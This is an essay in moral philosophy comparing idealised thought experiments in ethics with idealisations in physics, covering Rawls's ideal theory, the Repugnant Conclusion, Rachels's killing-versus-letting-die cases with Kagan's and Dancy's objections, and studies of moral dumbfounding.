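Ismael (2016), in *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory*, notes that Rawls kept a moderate scarcity of goods in his idealised society, for a reason he took from David Hume. If there were more than enough of everything, nobody would need rules for sharing it, and if there were far too little, self-preservation would override the rules. Rawls did assume away rule-breaking, which happens in every real society.

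### Newton's pendulum

Ismael thinks that critics who call this utopian have misunderstood its purpose. In the *Principia* (1687), Newton derived a law for a pendulum whose cord has no mass and which meets no friction or air. He knew that no such pendulum existed, and elsewhere in the book he used experiments with real ones to study the resistance of fluids. He used the imagined pendulum to study gravity. Friction and air have effects that vary from one pendulum to the next and obscure what all pendulums have in common. Without them, a reader can see what gravity does and how this follows from Newton's laws of motion. Since that was the law's purpose, it would be odd to criticise it for failing to describe a real pendulum.

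On Ismael's reading, Rawls's just society similarly shows what he means by justice, and how his principles follow from the original position, before we consider people who break the rules. The word "ideal" is unfortunate because it suggests something to imitate, whereas an ideal pendulum is just a simplified one. The omitted factor can be large. Engineers first study machines without friction, even though their main problem is dealing with friction and wear, and physicists sometimes leave out a factor because it would obscure the one they want to understand. In Musgrave's terms, Ismael is defending full compliance as a heuristic assumption, and she insists that it must later be relaxed.

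She illustrates the point with a restaurant bill. Suppose four friends have eaten equally and owe £120. If everyone pays, the fair share is £30. If one of them leaves without paying, the others need that figure to say what he owes them and why they have been wronged. But it doesn't settle how they should cover the missing £30. They might pay £40 each, or the friend who invited him might pay £60, and there are reasons for both. A physicist who adds drag back to a model of a pendulum has a rule for doing so, because Newton's second law applies to the total force. It is doubtful whether moral considerations combine by any such rule.

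Ismael's history of the pendulum also supplies an objection to Rawls. Every real pendulum shows the effects of gravity, friction and air together, so Newton had to work out all of them at once. He could present the pure case first only because he had already dealt with the other effects. But Rawls seems to have thought that philosophers should choose an ideal conception of justice and then move on to the non-ideal part of the theory. On this question Ismael sides with Rawls's critic David Schmidtz, who would start from a practical problem. She also thinks Rawls should have dropped any suggestion that the just society is something to aim at.

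### The gas law had evidence of its own

The philosopher of science Alexander Rosenberg, writing in the same 2016 collection, replied that scientific idealisations had support that Rawls's lacked. Scientists could trust the ideal gas law despite the false assumptions in its derivation, because experiments had confirmed the law well before anyone derived it. Robert Boyle published the relation between pressure and volume in 1662, but the molecular derivation became established only in the mid-nineteenth century. The derivation gained credibility by arriving at a law already known to be nearly right. Rawls's derivation of the principles of justice couldn't gain credibility this way, because nobody had confirmed those principles in advance.

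Ismael's own example supports Rosenberg here. Newton's derivation showed that a pendulum's period doesn't depend on its mass. People had known this about real pendulums since Galileo, and Ismael says that the agreement gave Newton's laws important early support. If real pendulums had behaved differently, the ideal pendulum would have shown just as clearly what Newton's laws imply, but the laws would have been false. One could also invent an ideal case for Aristotle's theory, in which a body ten times as heavy falls exactly ten times as fast. It would illustrate his theory very well even though real bodies don't fall that way.

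Ismael does offer Rawls a source of evidence. Rawls's theory has to agree with clear judgements that people already make, such as that slavery is unjust, much as Newton's theory had to agree with observed motions. In both cases, one draws consequences from first principles and compares them with beliefs that come from elsewhere. This gives Rawls's principles some independent support, but much less than the gas law had. Almost every modern theory of justice condemns slavery, so that judgement doesn't favour Rawls over his rivals. His most distinctive claim, that inequalities must benefit the worst-off, goes well beyond what most people were already sure of.

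Ismael is therefore right that Rawls can't be faulted for describing a society nobody lives in. But the credibility of physics doesn't carry over to his principles, so their defenders have to argue for them on other grounds.

### Ethics as model-building

Perhaps moral philosophers should compare their work with scientific models instead of with laws. Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, observes that philosophers who dispute whether ethics needs theories have borrowed the vocabulary of scientific theories but overlooked the role of models in science. Roussos argues that much work in ethics is already modelling. Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, want more of it, because models are more local and less ambitious than theories. People who disagree about first principles can use the same model to make their principles precise and find exactly where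 they differ. Copeland, in *Ethics as Generative Modelling*, discusses the trolley problem as an exploratory model.

If moral philosophers are modellers, they may be able to keep several incompatible models, just as a physicist treats a ball as a point for one purpose and a springy sphere for another. A counterexample may then show only where one of the models stops working. But moral models can conflict about the same act. If one implies that a patient should have the last hospital bed and another that she should not, her doctors can't follow both, and they need a reason from outside the models to choose between them.

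Population ethics looks more like modelling than most of moral philosophy does. Philosophers in this field compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and they represent each life by a number for how well it goes. According to total utilitarianism, the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare. In 1984 Derek Parfit pointed out that this implies that for any population of very well-off people, there is a better one, perhaps enormously large, in which every life is barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism avoids it, but implies that adding an excellent life makes the world worse if everyone else's life is slightly better.

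Several impossibility theorems show that the trouble doesn't come from one badly chosen theory. A simple argument of this kind uses three populations. In the invented figures, 100 stands for a very good life and 1 or 2 for a life barely worth living.

| Population | Lives | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| B | 10 billion at 101 and 1,000 billion at 1 | 2,010 billion | 1.99 |
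| C | 1,010 billion at 2 | 2,020 billion | 2 |

Going from A to B makes everyone in A better off and adds only lives worth living, so B seems better than A. C has as many people as B, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality, so C seems better than B. It follows that C is better than A. One can construct the same sequence from any population of well-off people. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must therefore reject one of the two steps, or deny that C must be better than A if C is better than B and B is better than A.

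This is alarming for anyone who hopes for a single true theory that respects all our intuitions. Roussos argues that thinking in terms of models offers a new way to understand such theorems and their bearing on ethics as a whole. For example, we could read them as results about an imagined setting in which welfare is an exact number, nothing except welfare differs, and everyone knows what will happen. Our intuitions would then conflict in that setting, but perhaps not in the choices people actually face. The philosopher Horta has raised a worry about two of these simplifications, perfect equality and certainty.

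We can test whether an idealisation is responsible for a result by removing it. *Population Ethics under Risk*, a paper on choices with uncertain outcomes, considers whether dropping the assumption of certainty would remove the impossibility. It does in a narrow sense because, as the paper explains, the traditional conditions don't rank uncertain prospects. But the conflict returns if we add the modest principle that one option is better than another if it leads to a better population however things turn out. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the populations in the table have the sizes shown or are ten times as large, B is better than A and C is better than B whichever way the coin lands, so the gamble on C is better than the gamble on A.

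The argument also works without perfect equality. If welfare in A ranges from 99.5 to 100.5, and in C from 1.9 to 2.1, with the averages unchanged, everyone in A still gains by the move to B, and C still has a higher total than B and far less inequality. The two idealisations make the argument easier to follow, but the conflict doesn't depend on them.

Another possible objection is that rights and justice also matter, and the model leaves them out. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* answers that the comparison holds these values roughly equal. The Repugnant Conclusion is therefore a problem for any moral theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal, and few theories deny that it does. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between A and C, but it doesn't establish how much weight welfare should have when rights and justice are also at stake.

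More realistic assumptions can also create difficulties that the simple model hid. Some theorists hold "variable-value" views, on which each additional person contributes less to the value of a population as it grows. Dean Spears and Orri Stefánsson tested these views in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). They assumed that humanity has a long and prosperous future, and that adding someone who is very well off by today's standards doesn't make the world worse. An invented formula shows the kind of problem they found. Let the value of a population be

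V = average welfare × n/(n + c),

where *n* is the number of people in billions and *c* determines how quickly extra people lose their importance. If every life is at 1, the value stays below 1 however many people there are. A large enough population at 100 is therefore better than any of these, and the formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it.

But *c* has to have some value. Suppose that 1,000 billion people live in all of history, with an average welfare of 125. Adding one more person at 100 avoids making things worse only if *c* is at least 250. When *c* is 250, one billion people at 100 have a value of 0.398 and 170 billion people at 1 have a value of 0.405, so the 170 billion barely worthwhile lives rank above the billion excellent ones. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that variable-value views imply countless particular rankings like this one, which should seem just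 as repugnant as the general conclusion the views were designed to avoid.

*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, by Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, gives philosophical and empirical reasons to think that climate policy may depend less on disputes in population ethics than philosophers have assumed. Where the rival theories recommend the same policy, a government can act without choosing between them, much as a physicist who doesn't know the law of drag can still be sure that a dropped ball won't exceed a certain speed.

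### What takes the place of measurement?

No instrument can measure whether A is better than C, so all these arguments test principles against judgements that people find hard to give up. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, ask how a model that describes people falsely could give them reasons to act. Following the philosopher Mark Colyvan, they distinguish normative idealisations, which describe people as they ought to be, from descriptive ones, which are simply false and usually make the model easier to work with.

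Their main example is expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which contains both kinds. It assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people sometimes don't, but arguably they should. It also assumes that preferences are continuous. Suppose a patient prefers twenty more years of life to ten, and ten to immediate death. Then there must be an exact probability at which the patient is indifferent between ten years for certain and a gamble between twenty years and immediate death. Few people have preferences that precise, and there is no obvious reason they should. Theorists assume continuity because it makes the mathematics convenient.

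Economists still use expected utility theory to give advice. Beck and Jahn describe a 2001 study by Bleichrodt and colleagues, who asked participants to rank medical treatments. Some treatments offered extra years of life for certain, while others offered a chance of extra years and a risk of instant death. The economists used the answers to fit a model of how people actually decide, then derived from it an expected utility model that was supposed to show how the participants should have ranked the treatments. A physicist whose formula gives the wrong period for a pendulum looks for a better formula, but these economists took the participants to be mistaken when their answers departed from expected utility theory.

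Colyvan argued in 2013 that idealisations in normative models need much the same justification as those in descriptive ones. Beck and Jahn see a difficulty that physicists don't face. The obvious defence of a false assumption is that it is close enough to the truth for the model's purpose, which for a normative model is to give correct advice. But to know that the assumption is close enough, one would already have to know the correct advice, and then one wouldn't need the model. Robustness analysis doesn't solve this problem. If a theorist replaces an assumption such as continuity with a different one, some of the recommendations will change, and the theorist has to know which ones should have stayed the same.

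Their argument seems right about a model as a whole but too pessimistic about particular omissions. Someone who has already accepted a principle can use it to check some idealisations. Suppose the principle is to minimise the expected number of deaths, and the trolley driver will certainly kill the one worker by steering towards her, but each of the five on the other track has only a probability *p* of dying if he doesn't. Steering is better as long as 5*p* is greater than 1, so the original verdict stands until the risk to each of the five falls to 20%. This calculation de-idealises the case by dropping the assumption of certainty, but the 20% threshold depends on the principle. If a driver may kill one person only to prevent certain deaths, the verdict changes as soon as *p* drops below 1, and the calculation doesn't show which principle is right.

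Beck and Jahn tentatively favour a more modest account of what normative models can do. On their account, people begin with verdicts they have good reason to accept independently of any model. The modeller finds a pattern in these verdicts and extends it to cases where nobody has a firm verdict. A model can therefore transfer justification from one case to another but can't create any.

Rawls called a similar procedure reflective equilibrium. One starts with considered judgements about particular cases and general principles that seem to account for them. Where they conflict, one revises whichever is less convincing, and continues until they fit together. Ismael points out that physicists also move back and forth between their first principles and the phenomena before using the principles to predict anything new.

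Thomson's later work on the trolley is a good example of such a revision. In 2008 she considered a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. If he isn't willing to do that, she argued, he can't decently turn it onto the one worker instead. She concluded that the bystander in her earlier case may not turn the trolley either. She had spent years trying to explain why he may, and withdrawing that verdict restored Foot's distinction between killing people and failing to save them.

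Physicists discard observations too, such as when they suspect a faulty clock. But they can check the clock against another without relying on the theory they are testing. In reflective equilibrium, as Brun notes, the result of a thought experiment doesn't by itself settle what anyone is justified in believing, and one may reject it. Two careful people can therefore reach different conclusions. One may decide that C is better than A, and that people recoil from this only because they can't imagine a trillion lives. The other may keep the verdict on A and C and give up one of the steps between them. Both then have consistent beliefs, and neither can point to a measurement the other has overlooked.

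The lack of measurements also makes it riskier to extend a pattern to new cases. A student who has timed only short falls can find out where the formula *gt* fails by timing a longer one. Most people's firm moral verdicts concern a few people at a time and uncertain outcomes. A principle that fits all those verdicts might still be badly wrong about a trillion lives, or about a driver who knows exactly who will die, and the only way to check it there is against more moral judgements.

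## Do moral considerations add up as forces do?

A philosopher who compares two stories that differ in one factor usually hopes to learn how that factor matters in other stories. Physicists generalise in the same way, with less worry, when they measure how gravity accelerates a body in a vacuum and then use the figure for bodies in air, in water or on a slope. This works because of how forces combine, and it is doubtful that moral considerations combine in the same way.

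### What gravity does in company

Suppose someone pushes a one-kilogram puck east across smooth ice with a force of 3 newtons. It accelerates eastwards at 3 metres per second per second. If a second person also pushes it north with 4 newtons, the total force is 5 newtons in a direction between the two, but the puck's eastward acceleration is still 3 metres per second per second. Forces combine by vector addition: if each force is drawn as an arrow and the arrows are laid end to end, the total is the arrow from start to finish. Each force contributes the same amount whether or not other forces are acting, so a physicist who knows the effect of gravity alone can account for other forces by adding them.

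John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, took the addition of forces as the model for a whole class of causes. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, he wrote, the body ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. He contrasted this with chemistry, where water has none of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead isn't the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. We can therefore work out the effect of a new combination in advance in mechanics, but chemists, at least in Mill's day, had to find it by experiment. Mill thought the mechanical pattern was the general rule and the chemical one the exception. Even chemical compounds follow the mechanical pattern in some respects, since a compound weighs as much as its elements together.

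Nancy Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, doubts that the separate forces exist. An electron and a proton attract each other electrically and, far more weakly, by gravity, but she holds that only the total force actually occurs. She also doubts Mill's account of motion, on which two people who pull a body equally hard in opposite directions cause it to move several feet to the left and several feet to the right, even though it stays where it is. Cartwright concludes that the law of gravity, read as a description of what happens to bodies, is false whenever another force is present.

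*On Component Forces in Physics* (2016) replies that component forces do exist, on historical and operational grounds. Wilson (2009) sets out Cartwright's case as five claims that are each plausible but can't all be true, which leaves open keeping the component forces and giving up something else. We don't have to settle this to predict where the puck will go, because adding the forces gives the right total whether or not the components are real.

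Cartwright's other doubt matters more here. She points out that mechanics is unusual in having a general rule for combining causes. A dissolved substance spreads from where it is concentrated to where it is dilute, and a simple law describes the flow. If the liquid is warmer at one end, the temperature difference also drives a flow, called the Soret effect. Physicists can add a term for this combination, but they can't use it to work out how other causes of flow combine. *The Composition of Forces* remarks that vector addition is so simple and powerful that many people have tried to apply it outside mechanics. Its success with forces gives little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

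### Forces that add and effects that don't

One of Mill's examples fits his principle less well than he thought. A stream fills a reservoir while a drain empties it, and he says the result is the same as if the drain had run for half an hour and the stream for half an hour afterwards. In a footnote he acknowledges that the drain would slow as the water pressure fell, but says this makes no difference to the principle.

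Calculating the effects of two flows separately can give a very different answer from calculating them together. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 litres, a stream adds 10 litres a minute, and a drain removes water at a rate of one tenth of the contents per minute. With both running, inflow equals outflow and the reservoir stays at 100 litres. If the drain runs alone for half an hour, about 5 litres are left, and half an hour of the stream alone then brings the total to about 305. The two flow rates add at each moment, but their effects over half an hour don't, because the water from the stream changes how fast the drain works.

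Air resistance behaves similarly when it grows with the square of the speed, as it roughly does for a ball. The drag points backwards along the ball's path, so its horizontal part is proportional to the total speed multiplied by the horizontal speed. If a ball moves only horizontally, at 30 metres per second, its horizontal drag is proportional to 30 × 30 = 900. If it also moves vertically at 40 metres per second, its total speed is 50, and its horizontal drag is proportional to 50 × 30 = 1,500.

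| Motion of the ball | Horizontal drag | Vertical drag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s horizontally | 900 | 0 |
| 40 m/s vertically | 0 | 1,600 |
| both at once | 1,500 | 2,000 |

If drag were proportional to speed, the bottom row would be the sum of the two above it. Because drag isn't, someone who measured the two motions separately and added the results would underestimate the drag in both directions.

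Without air, a ball thrown horizontally lands at the same moment as one dropped from the same height, because the sideways motion has no effect on the fall. In air, the thrown ball lands slightly later, because its sideways motion increases the upward drag. Suppose two balls have the size and weight of a tennis ball, and one is dropped while the other is thrown at 30 metres per second. When each is falling at 1 metre per second, the upward drag is about 0.2% of the dropped ball's weight and nearly 6% of the thrown ball's.

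The forces still add as vectors, since the total force on either ball is its weight plus the drag. But the sideways motion doesn't affect the drag by the same amount in every setting. A physicist can handle this by measuring drag at many combinations of speeds and finding the formula that links drag to those speeds.

### Duties as tendencies

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compared moral principles with laws of motion. He thought there were several basic kinds of duty, including keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, helping people and not injuring them. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle what one ought to do if nothing else about the act mattered morally. Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way he could help the victims of an accident. His promise still counts in favour of keeping the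 appointment, but he ought to stop and help.

Ross saw the same structure in physics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain way, but its actual motion depends on all the forces acting on it. Likewise, an act may tend to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tend to be right because it relieves distress, but whether it is right depends on its whole nature. The outweighed duty remains. The man who stops at the accident feels some compunction and owes his friend some kind of amends, much as a rope pulled equally hard from both ends stays still but goes taut.

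Ross also said the comparison with forces has a limit, because gravity causes its effects over time, whereas being untrue doesn't cause a lie to be wrong. He thought a lie's untruth and its wrongness were connected more like the properties of a geometrical figure.

Later in the chapter, Ross describes another difference, which is a stronger objection to moral arithmetic. He knows of no principle for getting from the separate tendencies to an overall verdict. One has to judge, as one judges a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others. He supposes that keeping a promise would do one person 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do someone else 1,001. He thinks the extra unit wouldn't justify breaking the promise and that only a much greater difference would, but he doesn't say how much greater. He also says that a prima facie duty is more or less binding according to the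 circumstances. Ross therefore holds that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, without claiming that it always counts by the same amount.

### Smith and Jones in the bathroom

A famous argument about euthanasia seems to need the stronger claim. In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment when a patient was about to die. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, argued that this policy rested on a morally unimportant distinction and devised two cases to prove it.

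Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He creeps into the bathroom, drowns the boy and makes it look like an accident. Jones will inherit in the same way and creeps in with the same plan, but as he enters he sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his doing anything.

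In Rachels's example, Smith killed his cousin and Jones let his cousin die. Rachels says this is the only difference between them, and that Jones behaved no better than Smith. If Jones pleaded that he had only let the boy die, nobody would accept this as even a partial excuse. Rachels also says that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. He thinks people believe otherwise because most killings they hear about have vicious motives, while most cases of letting die involve humane doctors.

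Rachels doesn't spell out every step, but the argument appears to run as follows:

1. Smith's case and Jones's case are alike except that one is a killing and the other a letting die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference here.
4. If a factor makes a moral difference anywhere, it makes one in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike.
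5. So the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference anywhere, including in hospitals.

Others have argued in the same style. In Thomson's pair of cases, Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee, while Bert only lets his wife die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) calls the general conclusion the Equivalence Thesis and describes it as a radical idea.

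The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports objections to each of the first two steps. Scott Hill denies that the cases are properly matched, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith could not merely let him die. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, and judges this man worse than Smith or Jones. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally on a par. She thinks that if the boy could be brought back to life only by killing the man responsible, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

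Most people still find it hard to see a difference between the two men, so we can ask what would follow if Rachels were right about them.

### Kagan's objection

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to step 4. He thought it depended on what he called the additive assumption, that an act's moral status is the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. Let *M* stand for the badness of everything the two cases share, such as the greed, the planning and the dead child, and let *K* be whatever badness killing adds. Then Smith's badness is *M* + *K* and Jones's is *M*, so the difference is *K*. If the difference is zero, *K* is zero, and if *K* is the same everywhere, it is zero in hospitals too.

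But *K* may not be the same everywhere. Suppose a rescuer is on her way to save five people from drowning. In one version, she has to leave a sixth person to drown elsewhere because there isn't time to save everyone. In the other, the sixth person is trapped on the only road, and she drives over him to reach the five. Many people think she acts rightly in the first version and wrongly in the second, although one person dies and five live in both. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a worse act.

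| Context | Letting one person die | Killing one person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an inheritance | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| To save five others | 0 | 60 | 60 |

No single value of *K* fits both rows. Someone who argued from the first row alone would conclude that killing is never worse than letting die, and the same reasoning from the second row would lead them to conclude that it always is. Kagan used this kind of conflict to argue against such inferences. If a second pair of cases is matched as carefully as Rachels's and gives the opposite result, then either both inferences are valid and prove a contradiction, or neither is valid.

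He also asked why moral factors should combine by addition rather than multiplication. A factor that triples the badness of a harm makes a great difference when the harm is serious and none when there is no harm. Kamm defends a more general claim, the principle of contextual interaction, which holds that a property can behave differently in different contexts.

Warren Quinn's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, could explain a pattern like the one in the table. He thinks the right not to be killed is harder to override than the right to be saved. Killing therefore needs a stronger justification, but an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. He draws a parallel with privacy, where the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter someone's home, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Suppose,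 with invented numbers, that letting one person die takes a reason of strength 2 and killing one takes a reason of strength 10. Saving five people supplies a reason of strength 5, which is enough to justify letting one die but not killing one. An inheritance supplies no justification, so neither Smith nor Jones is justified.

Something similar can happen with a crate on a rough floor. If friction can resist a push of up to 5 newtons, a push of 3 newtons leaves the crate where it is. Someone who saw only this might conclude that the push could be ignored. But if another person is already pushing with 4 newtons in the same direction, the extra 3 will start the crate moving. The push is equally strong in both situations, and the forces add in both. The observer went wrong by looking only at whether the crate moved. Similarly, if Quinn is right, a philosopher who looks only at how badly Smith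 and Jones behaved may miss a difference that shows up once somebody has a good reason to act.

### Reasons that change sides

Kagan objects that a factor may matter in some cases but not others. Jonathan Dancy goes further and says that the same factor may count for an act in one case and against it in another. He calls this the holism of reasons and sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*.

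Dancy's first example concerns belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But if I believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to think the thing is blue. Dancy insists that looking red is then no reason at all to think it is red, rather than a reason that has been outweighed. Reasons for action can change in the same way. If an act is illegal, that is usually a reason against it, but it may be a reason in favour if the point is to protest against a law that interferes with private life. Wiping a torturer's brow as he works may be considerate, but that doesn't make the act any better. And if someone promises not to keep his next three promises, it isn't obvious that each of the three still gives him a reason to keep it.

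If Dancy is right, Ross's weaker claim fails too, because a promise doesn't always count in favour of keeping it. Dancy also asks how Ross could have known that it always does. Ross thought we first see that one particular promise matters, then that others do, and then grasp the general truth by reflection, as a child learns from matches and balls that two and two make four. Dancy can't see what we could notice in one case that would guarantee the same result in all the others.

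The usual test of whether a feature matters is whether it would settle the question in a case where nothing else was relevant. Idealised cases in ethics are meant to be roughly like this. Dancy objects that no act can be merely kind, without any other features. He also argues that some features give us reasons only when other features do too, so a case with everything else removed would miss them. He compares the test to judging a footballer's contribution to today's win by asking what would have happened if no other players had been on the field.

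The football comparison suits factors that work together, but it doesn't fit a weightlifting team whose score is the sum of its members' lifts. Gravity is like a weightlifter on such a team, while the drag on a moving ball is more like a footballer. To know which comparison fits a moral factor, we have to look at the factor in more than one setting.

### Can fixed weights be saved?

Defenders of general principles have several replies to Dancy, some of which he sets out himself. One is to make the principle more complicated. Perhaps a promise is always a reason to act if the promised act isn't immoral and nobody extracted the promise by force. Dancy answers that the lack of force is an enabling condition, which must hold for the promise to be a reason, but isn't itself a reason to keep the promise. Hooker thinks the distinction between reasons and enabling conditions is unnecessary, and that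 even if it exists, it doesn't show that ethics can do without principles.

Another reply is that only less basic reasons vary. If my son expects to see me in London, that may or may not be a reason to go, depending on whether I promised him, but the duty to keep promises doesn't vary. Roger Crisp instead treats the virtues as constant, so an act's being honest or generous always counts in its favour. Some principles do look very hard to reject. It is difficult to think of a case in which causing pain to an animal doesn't count against an act at all, even when other reasons easily outweigh it, as with a vet's injection.

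Schwarz defends the claim that values add up. A standard counterexample is that happiness seems to make things better when a good person has it and worse when a wicked person does. Schwarz replies that what matters is whether people get what they deserve, as the happy good person does and the happy wicked person doesn't. Once desert is counted as a basic value, the values may add up after all. He treats additivity as a rule for thinking systematically about value rather than as a discovery about it. On his view, if our values don't add up, we should conclude that we haven't yet identified the basic ones.

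This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it doesn't help Rachels. We can always make a table like the one above additive by adding a factor, such as "killing someone in order to save others", and giving it the missing 60 points. The rescuer who drives over the man then differs from the one who leaves someone to drown in two factors instead of one. Smith and Jones differ only in the original factor, so we learn nothing about the new one by comparing them. To follow Schwarz's rule, we must know which factors are basic before we use a pair of cases to isolate one of them, but the pair was supposed to help us find that out.

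### What a pair of cases can still prove

Even if Kagan is right, paired cases can still refute universal claims. One well-matched pair in which killing is no worse than letting die is enough to refute the claim that killing is always worse when everything else is equal, however killing combines with other factors elsewhere. A reader who accepts the judgement about Smith and Jones is therefore committed to rejecting that claim, and to treating Jones's excuse as worthless in cases like his own.

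A pair of cases with different verdicts supports a modest positive conclusion. If the rescuer may leave one person to drown but may not drive over him, and the two versions really are otherwise alike, then killing makes a difference in that setting, perhaps only in combination with the fact that she is saving five others. This shows that killing can matter, but not that it matters by the same amount in a hospital, or that it matters there at all. Even Dancy allows that a feature's importance in one case is a good reason to look for it in the next, but he rejects the inference that it must therefore matter there too.

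A philosopher who wants a more general conclusion can test the same change in several contexts, as a physicist measures drag at several combinations of speeds. If killing seems worse than letting die when the motive is greed, mercy or rescue, it is more likely to seem worse in a fourth context too. This is ordinary induction, and a single exception can defeat the generalisation. The philosopher must also make a new moral judgement for every combination, much as Mill's chemist had to try each new mixture.

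For the medical question, it would be better to start with a hospital case, as Rachels does in his article. A patient is dying of throat cancer, in terrible pain that doctors can no longer relieve. He will die within days whatever they do, and he asks for it to end. The policy allows his doctor to stop treatment, but he may then suffer longer than if she gave him a lethal injection. The motive, the request and the prognosis are the same either way. A reader who judges that the doctor may give the injection has found an exception to the rule that doctors may never kill, and it would remain an exception even if Smith had behaved worse than Jones.

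## Can people set a factor aside when told to?

Rachels's cancer patient has only days to live, whatever his doctor does. Some readers won't quite believe this, because doctors do misjudge how long people have left, and they may object to the injection because he might have lived for months. That worry is reasonable for many real patients, but it doesn't apply to the patient Rachels described. An author who stipulates a fact needs readers to accept it when they judge the case, and psychologists have tested whether people do.

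### Where does the ball go?

We can check intuitions about motion against the right answers. Suppose a ball shoots out of a curved tube that lies flat on a table. Seen from above, it then travels in a straight line, because nothing is pushing it sideways any more. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked university students to draw the paths of objects in situations like this, and many drew a path that kept curving.

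Such answers fit impetus theory, an old idea that a push gives a body something that keeps it moving and gradually runs out. Physicists gave it up centuries ago, but it describes a chair shoved across a carpet quite well. Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty suggested in 2001 that people rely on it because it is fast. To predict a real object's motion from Newton's laws, they would first have to estimate friction and air resistance, which they can't see, and someone dodging a falling rock has no time to do that. If this is right, telling people to ignore friction may have little effect on their intuition, because they never made a separate estimate of friction that they could set to zero.

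This raises a doubt about the method of cases. If physicists had studied motion as Thomson studied trolleys, they might have compared a ball leaving a curved tube with one leaving a straight tube, noticed that the two paths seemed different, and concluded that a body keeps following the shape of its container after leaving it. That principle could fit the verdicts very well, but nobody could use it to land a probe on a comet. More reflection wouldn't necessarily help if the same fast process kept producing the verdicts.

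The comparison is a little unfair to imagined cases, which physicists have used with success. Galileo's argument about two stones tied together is an example, but it derives a contradiction from Aristotle's principle and doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about how the stones should fall. The comparison also doesn't prove that moral intuitions are mistaken, because we can't check them by observation, as we can check a prediction about a ball leaving a tube. It does give us a reason to be wary of intuitions about situations very unlike the ones in which people acquired them, and hardly anyone has had to choose between deaths that were certain to happen.

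### An act that harmed nobody

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) tried to remove harm from a moral question by stipulation. They interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked the students whether this was OK, then challenged those who objected, reminding anyone who mentioned harm that none had occurred.

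At first 20% of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others said they couldn't explain their view but just knew the act was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. Jonathan Haidt told Sommers (2005) in an interview that some students seemed flustered by it, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded".

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes other tests the students faced. One story involved cannibalism. The experimenter also invited them to drink juice after he had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls. For contrast, they discussed a man who steals a drug to save his wife, where the researchers expected them to weigh reasons for and against. Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict on Julie and Mark, and that people look for reasons afterwards. But this assumes that the students believed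 the act was harmless.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep the secret, with an average rating of 83. They gave only 25 to the claim that the relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. All 24 students rated at least one part of the story below 41.

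To see whether an interviewer could argue such doubts away, Royzman and colleagues ran a version of the original interview with 28 other students. Of these, 21 condemned the act. The interviewer told nearly all of them that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and none changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 seemed dumbfounded, agreeing at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. But when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that the act would have no bad consequences. Many had withdrawn their reasons about harm but still believed the act was harmful. Most of those asked about this said they had felt pressed to withdraw them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could happen.

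The interview had therefore changed what the students said much more than what they believed. When a philosopher answers a reader's doubt with "but I've stipulated that", the reader may likewise stop mentioning the doubt but still judge by it.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester, looking for people who were dumbfounded in the strict sense. Only 14 both believed that Julie and Mark had done no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Four of those 14 had condemned the act, compared with 68% of the whole group. After interviews, just one student still condemned it while accepting that he had no reason to.

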